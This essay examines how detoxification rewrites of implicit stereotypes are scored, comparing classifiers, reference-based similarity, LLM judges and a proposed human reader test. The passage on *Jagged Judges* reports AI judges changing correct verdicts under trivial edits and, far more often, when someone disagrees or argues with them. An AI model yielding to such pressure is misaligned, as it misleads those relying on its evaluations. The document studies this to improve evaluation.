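The most direct remedy is a classifier that recognises stereotypes. Suppose such a classifier gives "Girls don't like maths" only 0.10 for style and "Girls aren't keen on maths" 0.15. With the other toy scores unchanged, J falls to 0.10 for the copy and 0.13 for the paraphrase. The repair still scores 0.65 and now ranks first, so a good enough classifier would correct the ranking without changing the formula.

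Such a classifier is hard to get. HateBERT barely improved on Latent Hatred after training on ToxiGen, and some classifiers penalise sentences just for naming a group. A classifier with this fault would give "Girls don't like maths" a low style score because it mentions girls, and would count "People don't like maths" as an improvement. It would also mark down "Two girls from my class won the maths prize". A test set of only toxic sentences can't reveal the fault, because deleting every mention of girls would look like success.

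Having a language model write the training pairs creates a similar problem. Wang and colleagues asked Vicuna for a polite, non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence from ToxiGen and Latent Hatred. They counted 100% of the paraphrases as valid, but their check excluded only blank, irrelevant or nonsensical ones. "Girls aren't keen on maths" would have passed, and a classifier trained on pairs like this would learn to treat the polite version of a stereotype as harmless.

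### Comparing the output with a human rewrite

Another remedy is to give each test sentence a good human rewrite and reward outputs that resemble it. Protasov and colleagues propose a similarity score that gives a weight of 0.4 to the original and 0.6 to the human version:

SIM = 0.4 × cos(original, output) + 0.6 × cos(human version, output)

Suppose the human version is "One of my pupils doesn't like maths". The next table uses this formula and keeps the earlier toy values for style and fluency. It also adds a second reasonable repair, with 0.98 for style and 0.95 for fluency.

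| Output | Similarity to original | Similarity to human version | Combined SIM | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Girls don't like maths" (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| "Girls aren't keen on maths" | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| "One of my pupils doesn't like maths" | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| "Not everyone in my class likes maths" | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The repair that matches the human version now scores highest, but the other repair still scores below the copy. An insult like "moron" has a few obvious replacements, so two good rewrites will often look alike. But a stereotype can have many repairs, depending on what the writer meant, and one human version can't represent them all. Several human versions per sentence would help, though they would cost more.

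PAN's 2025 competition used a score of this kind, with an added rule that an output gets full marks for style if the classifier rates it less toxic than the human version. When the classifier finds no toxicity in either version, as can happen with implicit text, tiny differences in its ratings determine whether the output gets full marks, so an unchanged stereotype could easily get them.

Scores based on a human version also encourage a kind of overfitting. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes the system that led PAN's automatic ranking. The system wrote three candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the highest J, calculated using "the available reference neutral sentence". If Dang and D'Elia did this on the test sentences, they used the human versions to choose which answers to submit. A deployed system would have no human version to use. It could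 still choose candidates by the older J, which needs only the original to measure similarity, but for "Girls don't like maths" it would then choose the unchanged copy.

### How well the scores match human ratings

Protasov and colleagues checked which scores agree best with people. They used native speakers' ratings of about 16,600 outputs from 20 systems in nine languages. For each score, they calculated Spearman's correlation with these ratings, which measures how closely two rankings agree.

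The joint score from PAN's 2024 competition agreed least with human ratings in all nine languages. It measures fluency by the overlap of character sequences with a human rewrite, which had almost no correlation with people's fluency ratings in English and four other languages. A new joint score that compares the original, the output and the human rewrite agreed best with human ratings in five languages. A simpler version without the separate similarity score agreed best in the other four, including English.

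The older method of scoring how well a rewrite preserves meaning measures only its similarity to the original. In five languages, this score matched human judgments most closely, ahead of the one that also uses a human-written version. Protasov and colleagues warn that people may have favoured outputs that stayed close to the original and marked down good paraphrases.

This seriously limits what the study can show about stereotypes. The raters answered yes or no to whether an output kept the original's meaning, so they would probably have rejected "One of my pupils doesn't like maths", as ParaDetox's checkers would. A score that predicted these ratings perfectly would count it as a failure too. The test sentences were explicitly toxic, so this conflict would rarely have come up.

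### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge rewrites. For the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on human ratings of earlier rewrites. It judged rewrites of 100 sentences in each language. For toxicity, it compared each rewrite with the original and gave 1 if the rewrite was less toxic, 0.5 if equally toxic and 0 if more toxic. Fluency scores still came from the automatic measure.

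Comparing the rewrite with the original removes much of the advantage of copying, because a copy can't score more than about 0.5 for style even if the judge finds nothing wrong with the original. In Amharic, the copies fell to 0.38 and the leader of the automatic ranking rose to 0.61.

The judge also changed the order of the systems. In English, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from twelfth among the systems to a tie for first. The automatic measure had given it only 0.768 for similarity because the model reworded sentences freely, while the judge gave it 0.995. Nine systems beat the human rewrites in English under the judge, compared with none under the automatic score. The automatic score had favoured the human rewrites because it compared each output with them, so their own style score was perfect by definition.

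The judge scores free paraphrases of rude sentences better, but it would probably still fail on "Girls don't like maths". If an unchanged copy gets 0.5 for style, 1 for meaning and 0.95 for fluency, its overall score is the product, 0.48. The repair might get 1 for style, but the judge was trained on yes-or-no labels for meaning, so the repair gets 0 overall if the judge classifies its meaning as changed.

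### How stable and fair the judges are

Researchers could give a larger, general-purpose model better instructions, such as to ignore the loss of the stereotype when scoring meaning. But two 2026 studies suggest some caution about relying on its scores.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested how easily nine leading models change their verdicts when used as judges. The tasks included deciding whether 100 statements from ToxiGen were toxic. Averaged over all tasks, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts after trivial edits, such as adding random characters to the instructions or swapping the order of two arguments. A difference of a few points between two rewriters could therefore come from the judge, especially on a small test set.

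The models changed their verdicts much more often when someone disagreed with them. The table gives the average share of ToxiGen verdicts that changed, for yes-or-no answers and for ratings from 1 to 5. A rating counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

| Challenge | Yes or no | Ratings from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 19% | 10% |
| Counterargument | 14% | 12% |
| Claim of expert authority | 17% | 10% |
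| Claim that other reviewers disagree | 25% | 19% |
| Another model that adapts its arguments | 69% | 62% |

On the datasets with known answers, judges that changed their verdicts under pressure mostly made them worse. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so ordinary sentences would probably produce fewer changes. In a normal evaluation, nobody argues with the judge either. But some rewriting systems explain their edits, and an explanation such as "this version is respectful because..." gives the judge an argument for one verdict. Showing the judge only the sentences would be safer.

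Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) study fairness between groups in *When to Invoke*. They put different groups into the same sentence, such as "[group] should not be allowed to live here", and compare a model's toxicity scores. Their illustrative scores for three groups are 0.88, 0.69 and 0.78. If a model like this scored rewrites, replacing the first group with the second would lower the toxicity score by 0.19 and count as an improvement, even though the sentence would be just as hostile.

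Their remedy is to ask the model again when the scores vary too much, with instructions to judge the message and not the group. The trigger is a risk score

R = 0.5 × min(V, 0.25)/0.25 + 0.5 × E

where V is the variance of the scores for one sentence and E measures how much the model's treatment of each group varies across sentences. The model gets the new instructions if R is at least 0.35. For 0.88, 0.69 and 0.78, V is about 0.006, which adds only 0.01 to R. E would have to be about 0.68 to make up the difference, which is implausibly high for probabilities like these. The correction would almost certainly not run on the example that Ren and colleagues use to explain the problem.

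The new instructions also require the model to keep its scores within 0.02 of each other, so more equal scores mainly show that the model followed them. Equal scores aren't always right, either, because an implied claim can depend on which group the sentence names. "Asian people are great at maths" repeats a familiar stereotype, while "Welsh people are great at maths" would mostly puzzle people. Changing the group is still a good test for open hostility.

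### A test for implicit toxicity

A better test would check directly whether the rewrite still implies the harmful claim. Before any system rewrites "Get a man to look at the car before you buy it", annotators would write down the implied claim that women can't judge a car. They would also list the harmless points to keep, which here is only the advice to have someone check the car.

Readers who haven't seen the original would then read one output each and choose from several statements the ones that the writer seems to believe. Some of the statements should be decoys, because asking only about women and cars would put the idea in readers' heads. Other readers would see the original too and decide which of the listed points survived and whether the output added anything. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

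| Output | Readers who infer the claim about women | Advice kept? | Anything added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70% | Yes | No |
| "Have a man look over the car before you buy it" | 68% | Yes | No |
| "Enjoy your new car!" | 2% | No | Yes, good wishes |
| "Get a mechanic to look at the car before you buy it" | 4% | Yes | Yes, a mechanic |

The unchanged sentence serves as a baseline because some readers won't infer the claim even from the original. The polite paraphrase fails because almost as many readers still infer the claim, and "Enjoy your new car!" fails because it drops the advice. Only the last output passes both tests, though the writer should confirm that they meant a mechanic. These results should be reported separately, because multiplying them into one score would hide which fault a system has. AraDetox's raters already judged offence, meaning and additions separately.

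The readers should include members of the group concerned. In Gunturi and colleagues' workshop, non-Black participants missed slights that Black participants noticed, so averaging scores from a general crowd could make a poor rewrite look successful. Some remarks, such as "Your English is so good", depend on the situation, and for these readers would also need to see the previous message and know who is speaking to whom.

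The test also needs sentences that a system should leave alone. "My sister checked the car before I bought it" mentions a woman and a car and is harmless. "He told me to get a man to look at the car" reports a slight and should also stay as it is. Measuring how many of these sentences a system changes would help identify systems that react to any mention of women. "Women are shallow" contains no harmless point, so a system should decline to rewrite it, and an invented alternative should count as a failure.

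Human readers are expensive, so language models could score the rewrites first. *Jagged Judges* found that agreement among several models was the best cheap indicator of a reliable verdict. A developer could accept the verdicts on which several models agree and send the rest to people. People could also check a sample of the accepted verdicts, in case the models all miss the same stereotype.
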